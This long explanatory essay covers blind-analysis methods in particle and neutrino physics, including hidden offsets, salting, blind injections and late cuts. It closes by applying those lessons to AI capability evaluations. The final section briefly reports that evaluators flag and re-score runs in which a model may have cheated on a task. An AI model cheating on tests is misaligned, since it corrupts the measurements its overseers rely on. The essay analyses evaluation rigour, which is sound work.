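Chekanov's main objection to blinding is that, in some searches at the Large Hadron Collider, physicists understand the background only to within a few percent, while the data are precise to a few parts per thousand. A prediction made before unblinding will disagree with the data even if there is no new particle, and the analysts will have to investigate with the data open. For such searches, he recommends using standard selections written by people outside the analysis and checking any excess thoroughly afterwards. He also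 notes that blinding has produced no unexpected discovery beyond the Standard Model in recent decades. This is weak evidence against blinding, because open searches at colliders have made no such discovery either.

Klein and Roodman describe two more cases where a hidden box is unsuitable. In some measurements, physicists need the signal events to check the detector's efficiency and the rejection of background. In others, a person decides event by event what counts as signal, and Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind method can work for these. The second case matters for AI evaluations in which people read and score individual transcripts.

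A hidden box can also conceal a signal much larger than anyone expected. Klein and Roodman tell a story they heard from the Nobel laureate Burton Richter, who was looking for the decay of a pion into an electron and a neutrino. An earlier experiment had reported that this happened less than about once in a million decays, so he expected a tiny signal and concentrated on reducing background. Then he heard that an experiment at CERN had seen the decay at about one in 10,000, and he changed which events he was selecting. The signal was then obvious, and by his own account it "could have been seen on the first day".

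A box around the signal would have had the same effect on Richter, though nobody had hidden it from him. Klein and Roodman suggest letting analysts fully explore a subsample. Even a 10 percent sample would have contained about ten times as many of these decays as the old limit allowed in the full data set.

Hiding the signal region can also hide unexpected background. LUX, a dark matter experiment that used a tank of liquid xenon a mile underground, had to find the few stray particles that got through its shielding, and some of them could have been inside a hidden box. According to Symmetry, its scientists needed to look at all their data, so they chose salting, in which colleagues mix in fake signal events and reveal them only after the analysis is complete.

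## How can a result be hidden while the data stay visible?

Physicists who need to see all their data can disguise the answer instead of hiding events. Dunnington did this by leaving an angle unmeasured, and Alvarez proposed using random numbers to disguise the Stanford charges. Klein and Roodman say the approach works best when an experiment measures one precise quantity that doesn't depend directly on how many events it recorded. When the answer is a number of events, physicists have had to distort the count.

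### A missing piece of the apparatus

The Irvine group that tested Newton's law of gravity in 1985 hid its answer much as Dunnington had. It put a pair of 7.3-kilogram masses 105 centimeters from a torsion balance, a device that twists under tiny forces, and a 43-gram mass only 5 centimeters away. If Newton was right, moving all the masses to opposite positions would leave the twist almost unchanged. The group wanted to detect departures from Newton's law as small as one part in 10,000, but somebody outside the group kept the exact value of the 43-gram mass, and the group knew it only to within 1 percent. That uncertainty was a hundred times larger than the smallest departure it hoped to detect, so its members could not tell from the data whether they were heading toward agreement with Newton.

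Klein and Roodman think most modern experiments are too complex for this. Hiding one part of a large detector seldom hides the answer, and physicists often need to calibrate that part before the analysis ends. Some smaller experiments still use the method. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes one at a Japanese accelerator laboratory, where physicists expose muonium, an atom made of a positive muon and an electron, to microwaves and look for the frequencies that affect it most. A program adds a secret number, between −8 and +8 kilohertz, to every frequency the operators enter, which shifts the resulting curve without changing its shape. The program stores the number in encrypted form, and once the measurements are over, the team deposits it with someone outside the collaboration.

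The team had to choose a range of offsets small enough not to change the strength of the microwaves in the apparatus, but large enough to hide the result at the precision the team was aiming for. The team also measures two frequencies, whose difference gives the strength of the muon's magnetism relative to the proton's. A shared offset would cancel and leave that result visible, so the program draws a separate offset for each frequency.

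### KTeV's secret constant

Larger experiments usually put the secret number in their software. According to Klein and Roodman, KTeV was the first to use a hidden offset of this kind. It measured a quantity called ε′/ε, which describes a small difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays. Physicists get it from four decay rates: those of the long-lived and the short-lived neutral kaon, each decaying into two neutral pions or two charged pions. They divide the long-lived rate by the short-lived rate for neutral pions, do the same for charged pions, and then divide the first ratio by the second. The result, called the double ratio, equals

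1 − 6 × ε′/ε

KTeV wanted to measure ε′/ε (strictly, its real part) to within 1 or 2 × 10⁻⁴, which required knowing the double ratio to about one part in a thousand. A value of 20 × 10⁻⁴ would make the double ratio 0.988. But the detector did not catch the decays of the two kinds of kaon equally well, and KTeV had to use a simulation to correct for this by roughly 10 percent. An analyst who could see the answer would have had many chances to nudge it. KTeV's members knew that earlier experiments disagreed, and theoretical estimates ranged from a few × 10⁻⁴ to perhaps 15 × 10⁻⁴.

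KTeV therefore changed the program that fitted ε′/ε to the data, so that it displayed

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × ε′/ε + C

A random number generator chose the sign and the constant C, and the experimenters saw neither. It drew C from a Gaussian (bell curve) centered on zero with a width of about 60 × 10⁻⁴. The experimenters supplied only a seed, a starting number that makes the generator produce the same choices every time.

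Suppose, in units of 10⁻⁴, that the true value is 20, the sign is −1 and C is −47. The program displays −67. An analyst then tightens a cut, which moves the true result from 20 to 22, and the display changes to −69. The analyst learns that the cut shifts the result by 2 units, which helps in estimating a systematic error, but doesn't know whether the true result went up or down, or what it was originally.

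The analyst also learns almost nothing about the size of the answer from the display. If the analyst thinks the true value is either 0 or 30, a reading of −67 is about equally likely in both cases. This works only if C varies widely enough. Klein and Roodman recommend drawing it from a Gaussian that covers the earlier measurements and predictions.

The unknown sign mainly hides the direction of changes. With a sign of +1, the same analyst would see −27 and then −25. If the sign were known, an analyst hoping for a large ε′/ε would know that the tighter cut had moved the result in that direction. The first value would also give a weak hint about the answer, since −27 is about 1.4 times as likely if the true value is 0 as if it is 30.

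KTeV had to remove the sign flip early to evaluate its systematic errors fully, probably because physicists often know which way a correction should shift a result and can't check this while the direction is hidden. The constant C stayed in place, and KTeV unblinded its first result only a week before announcing it.

The offset hardly limited the analysts. They could still compare real and simulated decays in detail, for both neutral and charged pions. They could not combine the two sets of numbers into the double ratio, but KTeV's method kept the two analyses almost completely separate anyway.

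### When a plot gives the answer away

A secret constant hides the number that comes out of a fit, but a graph may still reveal it. BABAR ran into this problem when it measured sin2β, a quantity that sets the size of a matter–antimatter asymmetry in the decays of B mesons. The mesons came in pairs. Physicists looked for pairs in which one meson had decayed in a particular way, and used the other, called the tag, to work out whether the first had been a B meson or its antiparticle. They then plotted the time between the two decays, which could be positive or negative depending on which meson decayed first.

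If matter and antimatter behaved alike, the plots for the two kinds of tag would look the same. If not, one would lean toward positive times and the other toward negative times, and a larger asymmetry would produce a larger lean. BABAR could not have hidden the answer just by adding an offset to the fitted value of sin2β, because these plots would still have revealed it. The analysts needed the plots to check that their fit described the decay times properly.

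For its first measurements, BABAR plotted a disguised time instead:

hidden time = (+1 or −1) × tag × time + offset

The tag is +1 for one kind of meson and −1 for the other. Multiplying the times by the tag flips one of the two plots from left to right, so that both lean the same way and nearly coincide. They would still be lopsided around zero, so BABAR added a secret offset to hide where zero was. The shape was still somewhat asymmetric, but statistical scatter concealed this in the limited number of decays BABAR had. The fit itself used the true times.

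Even then, drawing the fitted curve over the data would have revealed the result, because a smooth curve has no scatter to obscure it. BABAR allowed its analysts to plot only the residuals, the differences between the data and the curve. Residuals show whether a fit is good without revealing the fitted result.

By its third public result, BABAR had found an easier method, plotting both kinds of meson together so that the asymmetry vanishes. Its experience had shown that this combined plot was enough to check the fit. Klein and Roodman recommend making any blinding scheme as simple and narrow as possible, and BABAR simplified its scheme by learning which plots its analysts needed.

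### The muon g-2 clock

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, hid both a part of its apparatus and the numbers in its software. It measured how strong a magnet the muon is. In the simplest theory, g, a number that describes this strength, is exactly 2. Particles that briefly appear and disappear around the muon raise g slightly, and physicists express the excess as (g − 2)/2, about 0.00116592. Undiscovered particles could change this value too. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had measured a value about 2.4 parts per million (ppm) from the theoretical prediction, according to *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020). The Fermilab team therefore knew which result would confirm Brookhaven's and which would remove the hint of new physics.

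The experiment stored muons in a magnetic ring and measured two frequencies, whose ratio gives the result. One is the rate at which the muons' spins turn relative to their direction of travel, and the other measures the strength of the magnetic field. Earlier, at Brookhaven, two groups had each analyzed one frequency with its own hidden offset, and they combined their results only after both had finished. Fermilab's analysts also put software offsets on both frequencies (*The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab*, 2019), and the collaboration had outsiders alter the clock.

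When a muon decays, it produces a positron, and the number of high-energy positrons reaching the detectors rises and falls as the muons' spins turn. Measuring the frequency of this oscillation requires an accurate clock. The master clock nominally ran at 40 MHz, but outsiders had shifted it to somewhere between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz, as Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, the collaboration's full account of its last and largest data set. The clock therefore ran 25 to 75 ppm slow, which made the measured spin frequency too high by the same proportion. The analysts could study every positron, but they couldn't calculate the true spin frequency without knowing the clock's exact frequency.

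Two Fermilab staff members from outside the collaboration set the clock, according to *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (Albahri, Anastasi and colleagues, 2021), which covers the first year of data. Only two outsiders knew the real frequency, according to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022). The clock was kept in a covered, locked crate that the collaboration could not open, and independent Fermilab scientists checked it every week.

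A clock whose frequency is hidden for years could drift unnoticed, which would ruin the measurement. To guard against this, the collaboration mixed the clock's signal with that of a second blinded clock, which had an independent link to GPS. The collaboration could then monitor the difference between the two frequencies for problems without learning either one.

Each analysis team also had a software offset. In the first year, a team chose a phrase, and a standard program turned it into an offset drawn almost uniformly between −24 and +24 ppm. The same phrase always produced the same offset, so a team could rerun its analysis without writing the offset down. A determined member could presumably have recovered the number from the phrase and the program. Some weak points are acceptable in this kind of blinding because its purpose is to keep honest people from biasing their own results. The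 clock was much harder to get around, because programming could not reveal its frequency.

Five teams analyzed the final data, using four ways of reconstructing the positrons and ten variations of the fit. Each team had its own unknown offset, so the teams were blind to each other's results as well as to the true answer. With a single shared offset, they could have compared numbers from the start, and a team whose result stood out would have searched harder for mistakes than the teams that agreed. Klein and Roodman recommend different seeds for competing teams for much the same reason, followed by a switch to a common seed when it is time to compare.

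Fermilab set a strict order for comparing results. Each team first had to finish its analysis, and reviewers then independently examined the details and the systematic uncertainties. The teams could switch to a common offset, which was still unknown, only after this review. They could then check whether their results agreed without learning the actual frequency. In the first year, this step produced eleven results for the largest subset of the data, ranging from −82.34 to −82.74 ppm relative to a reference frequency. The results should have been close because they came from largely the same positrons. All of them still contained the common offset and the error in the clock, so nobody could tell how they compared with Brookhaven's result.

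An offset also preserves the differences between subsets of the data, because it moves them all by the same amount. In the final data, one batch differed from the rest. The collaboration checked the experimental conditions and found that the next batch was back at the average. It kept the odd batch, which shifts the final ratio by 24 parts per billion (ppb), compared with a total uncertainty of 139 ppb.

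Blinding could not protect results that were already public. While working on the final data, the collaboration found three corrections to its earlier measurements, including a sign error in part of one of them. All three shifted the two earlier results in the same direction, by a total of 50 and 98 ppb. The members knew those results, but they settled the corrections before unblinding the new measurement, so nobody could choose corrections to make the old and new results agree.

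The collaboration had to agree unanimously that the analysis was mature before the final reveal. For the first result, the reveal took place at a video conference on 25 February 2021. According to Magnetics Magazine's *Game Changer*, two leading members of the experiment opened an envelope containing the clock frequency and entered the number into their computers. The result was consistent with Brookhaven's.

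The Muon g-2 collaboration held its last unblinding meeting on 20 May 2025 (Lusiani, 2025, slides) and submitted its paper on 3 June (University of Liverpool, *Muon g-2 announces most precise measurement of the magnetic anomaly*, 2025). The new result agreed with the collaboration's earlier ones and was compatible with the Standard Model prediction, which theorists had by then revised.

Theorists had their own reasons to work blind even before that revision. Part of the prediction comes from the effects of particles made of quarks, which theorists can estimate from electron–positron collision data or calculate from first principles. By 2024 a new collision experiment had contradicted the older ones, and the first-principles calculations were in tension with estimates from the older data. Anyone making a new estimate from the collision data knew whether a given answer would preserve or remove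 the discrepancy with the muon measurement.

*Muon g-2* (2024) describes a blinding scheme for such estimates. One person, the "blinder", picks five secret seeds, which a program uses to apply a different offset to each type of collision outcome. The program also uses different offsets for plots and totals, so that a plot does not reveal a total, the kind of leak that BABAR had to close. When the separate analyses are complete, the blinder enters one seed, which leaves a common offset on everything so that the results can be compared. The blinder enters the other seeds later. The drawback is that analysts cannot fully judge the effect of a new data set or a change in method until after unblinding.

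### Spoiling the count

None of this works well when the answer is a number of events. Suppose an experiment has 100 events, and a program adds a secret 60 and displays 160. The analysts can count the events in their plots. Even if they looked only at the display, they could infer the true count from the size of its fluctuations, which would be about 10 for a count of 100 and about 13 for a count of 160. They could also infer it by making a cut that removes half the events, which would lower the display by 50 rather than 80. Klein and Roodman conclude that no simple offset can hide a count, and the same would be true of the number of times an AI model succeeds in a test.

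A hidden box can protect a count, but it also stops physicists from studying the signal events, which they sometimes need to do. Klein and Roodman's alternative is to add an unknown number of fake signal events, remove an unknown number of events, or both.

The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO), a tank of heavy water in a Canadian mine, did both. It measured the neutrinos reaching Earth from the Sun, some of which split a heavy hydrogen nucleus in the tank and released a neutron. SNO counted these neutrons to work out the total number of neutrinos. For the second phase, the collaboration dissolved about two tons of ordinary salt in the water to make the neutrons easier to detect. It had already published a result from the first phase and didn't want that result to influence the second.

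Cosmic-ray muons knock neutrons loose as they pass through SNO's tank, and the collaboration normally discarded everything it recorded in the 20 seconds after a muon. For the blind analysis, it left a small gap in this 20-second rule, close to the roughly 5 milliseconds that a neutron typically takes to be captured. Some of these extra neutrons then passed into the final sample. The collaboration did not know the gap's position or width, so it did not know how many neutrons had come through. The gap let in roughly as many neutrons as the physicists expected from solar neutrinos.

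Adding an unknown number of events doesn't fully hide the result, because the real count can't be larger than the count physicists see. If they expect 1,000 solar neutrons and see only 900 after the addition, they know the real count is lower than expected. They may then look harder for reasons the detector missed events than for background they forgot to subtract. SNO therefore also removed an unknown fraction of all its events, between 20 and 40 percent.

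Suppose there are 1,000 real neutrons. The hidden gap lets in 600 more, and the program then removes 30 percent, which leaves 1,120. An analyst who knows the rules can work out that there were between 1,400 and about 1,870 neutrons before the removal. But the analyst doesn't know how many of those were added, so they cannot tell whether the real count is above or below 1,000.

Klein and Roodman say that the count then gives no information about the answer. This is true for the modest differences that tempt analysts to look for errors on one side only, but it is slightly too strong as a general claim, since a count of 50 would alarm anybody.

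Removing events can also work on its own, and Klein and Roodman think it would suit almost any experiment. Unlike prescaling, it leaves most of the data visible, and the analysts don't know what fraction is missing.

SNO put its missing events back, took the extra neutrons out and repeated its fits shortly before publication. The first phase had given a neutrino flux of 5.09 million per square centimeter per second, with an uncertainty of roughly 0.6 million. The blind second phase gave 4.90 million, with an uncertainty of a little under 0.4 million. Roodman's complaint that agreement with earlier results proves nothing applies much less here, because the analysts could not see whether they were getting closer to the first-phase result.

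### What makes salt believable

The dark matter experiment LUX used salting, which adds fake events to the data, much as SNO added neutrons. LUX assembled the fakes from pieces of real calibration recordings. Its analysts could inspect any event and look for unexpected background, but they could not be sure that an event resembling dark matter was real. They therefore had less reason to get excited about a promising event, and if they found an excuse to discard an awkward one, it might turn out to be a fake that should have passed.

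Salt, or fake events mixed into the data, hides a result only if there is enough of it. Suppose 400 real events, which may be dark matter or ordinary background, pass a search's cuts along with 100 salt events. A count of 400 normally fluctuates by about 20, and the salt is about five times that. An analyst who sees all 500 events and doesn't know how many are fake cannot identify an excess of 50. Five salt events would hide very little, although they could still make analysts careful about discarding individual events.

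Salt also has to look like the signal in every property that the analysts might examine. Klein and Roodman say that simulations can sometimes produce convincing events, including noise and instrument quirks, but are often not realistic enough. Real detector events that closely resemble the signal are usually better. SNO compared the energies of its muon-produced neutrons with those of neutrons from a radioactive source and of simulated solar neutrons, and all three distributions looked much the same. The only clear difference was the preceding muon, so SNO had to keep the position and width of the gap secret. If analysts notice a flaw in the salt, they can separate the fakes from the data, perhaps without meaning to, and are no longer blind.

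It also helps to add the fake events, or "salt", early, because one that enters at the last step may skip the noise, reconstruction errors and cuts that a real event would go through. LIGO added its fake signals at the start. In a blind injection, a few authorized people secretly moved the detector's mirrors as a passing gravitational wave would, and the rest of the collaboration had to find the signal and decide whether it was real.

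In September 2010, LIGO and its European partner Virgo recorded a strong signal, nicknamed the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. They analyzed it for about six months and drafted a paper. In March 2011 they opened an envelope and learned that the signal was a fake that had been deliberately injected into the data. The exercise tested the whole process of making a discovery, which adding an offset to a final number cannot do, but it took many people months. When the first real signal arrived in September 2015, some of LIGO's scientists initially wondered whether it was another injection.

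## What happens when the result is revealed, and what does blinding miss?

Before a collaboration reveals the hidden result or data, it must agree on who decides when the analysis is ready and what the analysts may still change once they know the answer.

### Who decides, and what they settle first

Klein and Roodman suggest that collaborations require a wider group's approval before analysts reveal the result, as BABAR did. Large collaborations struggle to check all their papers properly. A blind phase lets other members review the work before anyone has seen the answer, so a result they like cannot make them more lenient.

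Lyons says that when several groups analyze the same data, the collaboration should decide how to present its result before comparing the groups' numbers. Experiments at LEP often had several overlapping analyses of one quantity. They commonly chose one beforehand as the official result and used the others as confirmation.

Searches that find nothing also need reporting rules. If an experiment with no signal reports an interval with both an upper and a lower limit at 90 percent confidence, the lower limit will still be above zero about 10 percent of the time, which looks like a hint of dark matter. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021), by Baxter, Bloch and colleagues from a dozen dark matter collaborations, recommends choosing in advance how strong an excess must be before a collaboration publishes a lower limit. XENON1T, for example, would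 not show one for anything under 3 sigma. If a team chooses the type of interval after looking at the data, the interval may no longer contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

### Changing the analysis afterwards

Lyons describes an unwritten rule that nothing should change after unblinding "unless people would regard you as stupid not to do so". His example is a dark matter search in which every candidate event occurred at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. Nobody would publish those as dark matter. Less extreme cases are harder, because whether it seems stupid not to make a change may depend on whether people like the result.

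Klein and Roodman consider what analysts should do if they open a hidden box, find events that are clearly background, and realize that they forgot an obvious cut. The analysts can keep the events and accept a weaker limit, or apply the cut and work out how the whole procedure affects the statistics. With three events in the box and no background subtracted, the upper limit at 90 percent confidence is 6.7 signal events, but it drops to 2.3 if the late cut removes all three. Klein and Roodman say that experiments should ideally decide in advance which option they would take.

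In the second case, there are more events than expected, but they don't look like the signal. The analysts may interpret them as background, though Klein and Roodman warn that judging individual events after the fact is very difficult. Some experiments avoid the problem with a statistical fit that already includes how signal-like each event is. In either case, analysts must not adjust the cuts to remove or keep particular events.

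Klein and Roodman otherwise allow analysis to continue after unblinding, provided that the publication describes the full procedure and identifies any selections the analysts added late. They also see no reason to publish a result that the analysts know is wrong just because the analysis was blind. Disclosure does not remove the bias from a late change, but it lets readers discount the result if they find the reason for the change unconvincing.

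### LUX adds two cuts

LUX, the dark matter experiment that salted its data with fake events, made this kind of late change. *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (Akerib, Alsum and colleagues, 2016) describes a search covering 332 days of data. A particle that hits the liquid xenon produces a flash of light and frees electrons, which cause a second flash when they reach the gas above. Someone outside the collaboration kept the list of when the fake events occurred, and LUX asked for it only after fixing its selection rules, efficiencies and statistical models.

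Once the fakes were removed, the team found two kinds of odd events in the remaining data. In one, about 80 percent of the first flash had reached a single light sensor at the edge of the top array. Light from the liquid would have spread out more, so this light had probably leaked in from outside the main volume. In the other, the first flash was concentrated at the top and lasted too long, as would happen if a particle had deposited its energy in the gas. Both kinds were accidental pairings of two unrelated flashes.

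LUX wrote a cut for each. It tuned the cuts only on calibration data, and each kept more than 99 percent of genuine signal-like events. LUX stated in the paper that it had developed them after unblinding. The final data were consistent with background alone, and the limit for dark matter particles heavier than 80 GeV was about four times better than LUX's earlier one.

This is about as good as a late change can be. Both cuts have a physical justification that does not depend on the result, and the analysts tuned them on calibration data, so they could not shape them around particular events in the search. However, the analysts already knew which events were left when they looked for a reason to reject them, and using calibration data can't remove that influence. The search was also not entirely blind, since about a tenth of the data came from before the salting started.

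Baxter and colleagues say one advantage of salting is that it gives analysts a chance to spot rare backgrounds while still blind. LUX, however, identified two such backgrounds only after it had removed the salt, possibly because an odd event in salted data might just be a badly made fake.

### MiniBooNE raises its minimum energy

Physicists on MiniBooNE, a Fermilab neutrino experiment, changed their analysis before they unblinded the data but after they had learned something about the hidden events. An earlier experiment, LSND, had reported evidence of muon antineutrinos turning into electron antineutrinos. Together with other neutrino results, this would have required a new type of neutrino or some other new physics. MiniBooNE sent a beam of muon neutrinos into a tank of mineral oil and looked for electron neutrinos. If LSND was right, the physicists expected about 163 extra events above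 a background of 358.

Aguilar-Arevalo, Bazarko and colleagues (2007), in *A Search for Electron Neutrino Appearance at the Δm²∼1 eV² Scale*, explain how the collaboration opened its data in steps:

1. The analysts developed their cuts using only data that, according to simulations, could contain almost no signal.
2. With the cuts final, a program fitted the hidden data between 300 and 3,000 MeV without revealing the fitted values. It compared the data with the expected background plus the best-fitting signal, and reported only a chi-squared for each of several properties.
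3. Most of the comparisons were good, but for the energy visible in the detector, a mismatch that large had only a 1 percent probability.
4. The collaboration then looked harder at its backgrounds, especially at low energies, where they are difficult to model. It also released the size of the mismatch in each energy range, but not whether the data were above or below the prediction. This strengthened its suspicion of the low energies.
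5. The analysts found no specific mistake. They did find that raising the minimum energy of the fit to 475 MeV would remove a lot of background and cost little sensitivity. They made that change and opened the full data set.

Between 475 and 1,250 MeV there were 380 events, an excess of 22 with a statistical error of 19 and a systematic error of 35, so the result gave no evidence for LSND's effect. Below 475 MeV there were 96 more events than expected, with a statistical error of 17 and a systematic error of 20. Combining these errors in quadrature makes the excess about 3.7 sigma. It did not fit the simple model of neutrino oscillation that MiniBooNE was testing, and the collaboration said it was still investigating the cause. A later MiniBooNE paper, *A Search for Electron Antineutrino Appearance at the Δm²∼1 eV² Scale* (2009), gives the low-energy excess as 3.0 sigma between 200 and 475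 MeV.

The staged check revealed a disagreement but not its direction, so the collaboration could not have raised the minimum energy to hide an excess. But it did use information from the hidden region to decide which part of that region to exclude, and the excluded part contained the experiment's most surprising result. A strict critic would say that the main analysis was therefore only partly blind. The collaboration partly addressed this by plotting the low-energy events anyway and explaining why it had excluded them from the fit.

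### A badly connected cable

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light over the 730 kilometers through the Earth's crust from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. According to *About Statistical Questions Involved in the Data Analysis of the OPERA Experiment* (2011), they arrived 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4, which makes the result about 6 sigma. *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012) describes a burst of new theories that would allow neutrinos to go that fast.

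The cause was the timing system, according to the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* by Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011). A GPS receiver on the surface sent time signals to OPERA's underground master clock through 8.3 kilometers of optical fiber. The collaboration had measured the delay in this fiber in 2006 and 2007, before it collected the data. When it repeated the measurement in December 2011, the delay was 73 nanoseconds longer. By mid-February 2012 the team had traced the difference to an optical cable that was not properly connected. Less light was reaching the clock, so its electronics took longer to respond and the detector recorded every neutrino as arriving too early.

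The clock's oscillator was also off by 0.124 parts per million, which added up to as much as 74 nanoseconds over each 0.6-second timing cycle. This error made the neutrinos look late, so it partly cancelled the first fault. After corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with statistical and systematic errors of about 7 and 8 nanoseconds, which is consistent with the speed of light.

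No blinding method could have caught either fault. The cable delayed the time signal by the same amount whether or not anyone could see the answer, so an unbiased analyst would still have got 60 nanoseconds. Measuring the fiber again during data-taking would have helped. OPERA had checked other parts of the experiment carefully. Swiss metrologists had calibrated the clocks at both ends, German metrologists had verified the link between them, and surveyors had measured the distance to within 20 centimeters, which light covers in under a nanosecond.

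Repeating the measurement didn't expose the problem either. In November 2011 OPERA released a second version of its result, which included a test with much shorter pulses of protons. This addressed critics' concern that the original long pulses might bias the timing, but the new test relied on the same faulty clock.

Klein and Roodman say that blind analysis solves "one and only one problem", the influence of the experimenter's expectations. Physicists still have to measure and correct errors in the instrument or the method, or include them in the systematic uncertainty. Baxter and colleagues report that XENON1T's first result used a statistical approximation that made the search look about 50 percent more sensitive than it was, an error the collaboration corrected in its second run. Blinding doesn't prevent this kind of error, because analysts can freeze an analysis that contains a bad approximation.

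Blinding also does not stop fraud, which Klein and Roodman explicitly leave out of their review. A physicist determined to get a particular answer can look in the box early or alter the data before anyone adds an offset.

### Delay, awkward checks and missed surprises

Blinding also has drawbacks, most obviously delay. Lyons says a blind analysis usually takes longer. Klein and Roodman reply that in the experiments they review, blinding slowed the work only because analysts checked it more carefully before unblinding. Neither source gives figures. Some of the extra time probably replaces later checking, but it still delays a graduate student who is waiting to publish.

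Some checks are difficult or impossible while the answer is hidden, as KTeV found when it had to remove its secret sign early. Klein and Roodman accept this limitation and recommend hiding as little as possible, so that few checks have to wait.

A more serious problem is that blinding can hide surprises. Baxter and colleagues note that analysts who mask the signal region may not discover a rare background until they remove the mask, when any remedy is open to suspicion. They describe alternatives that keep all the events visible. Some detectors have an extra sensor, called a veto, that identifies events that cannot be dark matter, such as those caused by a cosmic ray nearby. Analysts can hide the veto signal from themselves and study every event without knowing which ones are still candidates. This works poorly if the vetoed events don't resemble the signal. In a search for neutrinos from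 dark matter in the Sun, analysts at the ANTARES neutrino telescope shifted the time of each event by a random amount, so they could inspect every event without knowing whether it had come from the Sun's direction.

Baxter and colleagues recommend common standards for much of the analysis but leave decisions about blinding to each team. Either they did not think one method suits every detector, or they could not agree on one.

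### Golub's case against blinding

Robert Golub, a physicist at North Carolina State University, thinks the benefits of blinding do not justify these drawbacks. In *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023), he argues that Klein and Roodman's own review supports the opposite conclusion. He says medicine adopted blinding to solve a real problem, but there is surprisingly little evidence of experimenter's bias in physics. In the historical measurements that Klein and Roodman plotted, the big shifts in value coincide with big improvements in accuracy. Golub takes this as a sign that techniques changed, not that experimenters were following one another.

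Golub has a point about those plots, which Klein and Roodman themselves interpret cautiously. But the case for bias also rests on episodes like the split A2, which he does not discuss. He accepts that earlier values have influenced when physicists stopped looking for errors, and that blinding "would evidently help". This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that the problem may not exist.

Golub's main concern is systematic error. Physicists often learn what can go wrong in an experiment only while taking and analyzing data, and he argues that hiding the answer deprives them of one of their best clues. OPERA offers some support for this, since the collaboration found its faults only after it had an answer that almost nobody believed. But if the cable had shifted the neutrinos toward the expected time, an open analysis would have given nobody a reason to check it. Blind analysts can also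 notice a strange answer once they unblind, and Klein and Roodman allow them to act on it.

His other examples are mixed:

- **KTeV's hidden sign.** Golub says this was overzealous, and he is probably right. But the secret constant stayed in place, so only part of the scheme got in the way.
- **Richter's missed decay.** Golub calls this a case where blinding was a serious obstacle, but Richter was not working blind. If anything, the story shows how an expectation can mislead a physicist who can see all the data.
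- **The Irvine gravity experiment.** The group published its blind result and later published an improved analysis. Golub sees this as publishing a result known to be wrong. Klein and Roodman mention only improvements, which need not mean that the first result was wrong, and publishing both versions allowed readers to compare them.

Golub also discusses Klein and Roodman's doubts about blinding when people judge events one at a time. Klein and Roodman offer no solution, and the problem still limits where physicists can use blinding.

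He ends with his mentor's saying that experimental physics is really about character. Character is a good defense against fraud but a weaker one against the unconscious bias that worried Dunnington.

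## Which choices in an AI evaluation can bend once the result is known?

Physicists found that expectations can bias a measurement when analysts tune their cuts, select events or runs, or stop looking for errors too soon. All three can happen in an AI evaluation. Evaluators choose which version of a model to test, how hard to work on elicitation and when to stop, which runs to throw out as broken, how to score cheating, which statistical model to fit, and how to turn mixed results into a verdict. The comparison with physics is an analogy, since AI evaluators don't describe their work that way. The published cases show how far reasonable choices can move a result, but none of them proves that anyone made those choices to get the result they wanted.

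*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) catalogues similar choices in psychology and economics experiments that use language models as subjects. The cost of recruiting people limits how many versions of an experiment a researcher can try, but with a language model, another version takes seconds and costs pennies. Published papers often don't mention the versions a researcher abandoned. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to drift toward a number just seen, varying the model, the system prompt, the treatment of outliers and other details. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

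Capability tests are less flexible than this, because changing the outlier rule won't enable a model to write an exploit it otherwise couldn't. But evaluators compare the score with a threshold, and if the two are close, a small change can put the score on the other side.

### Which model, and how hard to try

A developer saves many snapshots of a model during training, and their abilities differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Opus 4.6, covers several snapshots, including "helpful-only" ones without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some did better on biological and chemical weapons tests, and others on cyber or autonomy tests. An evaluator who has seen the scores could find a good reason to treat one snapshot as representative, much as an analyst chooses among equally good cut positions. Anthropic avoided this by using the highest score that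 any snapshot achieved.

Even a single named model can give different answers to the same question. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent identical requests to language models acting as judges, which ranked ten candidate answers. They had required agreement of at least 0.99 between a ranking and its repeat the next day, but they got 0.78. Repeats on the same day agreed no better, so the delay was not the cause. On shared servers, the calculations vary slightly with how many other requests the computers are handling. The candidates were nearly tied, and Zhu and Zhang concede that their tasks were something of a worst case. Still, an evaluator who reruns a model or an automated grader may get a different result without changing anything, and can then choose which one to believe.

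Elicitation has no natural end, since there is always another prompt or tool to try. An evaluator who hopes for a low score can stop when the score is low, and one who expects a high score can keep going until they get one. This is stopping bias. In physics, correcting an error may move the answer up or down, but better elicitation almost always raises the score, so stopping early nearly always makes a model look safer.

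The effort put into drawing out a model's best performance can make a large difference. In an Anthropic test of making code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. If Anthropic had stopped at the standard scaffold, it would have concluded that the model fell well short of the 300-fold mark.

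### Which runs count

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization tests a model on software tasks. METR first adjusts its scaffold on a small development set, partly to remove "spurious failures", which are not caused by a lack of ability. It then runs each task in a larger set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Software and staff then flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review these and re-score them where necessary.

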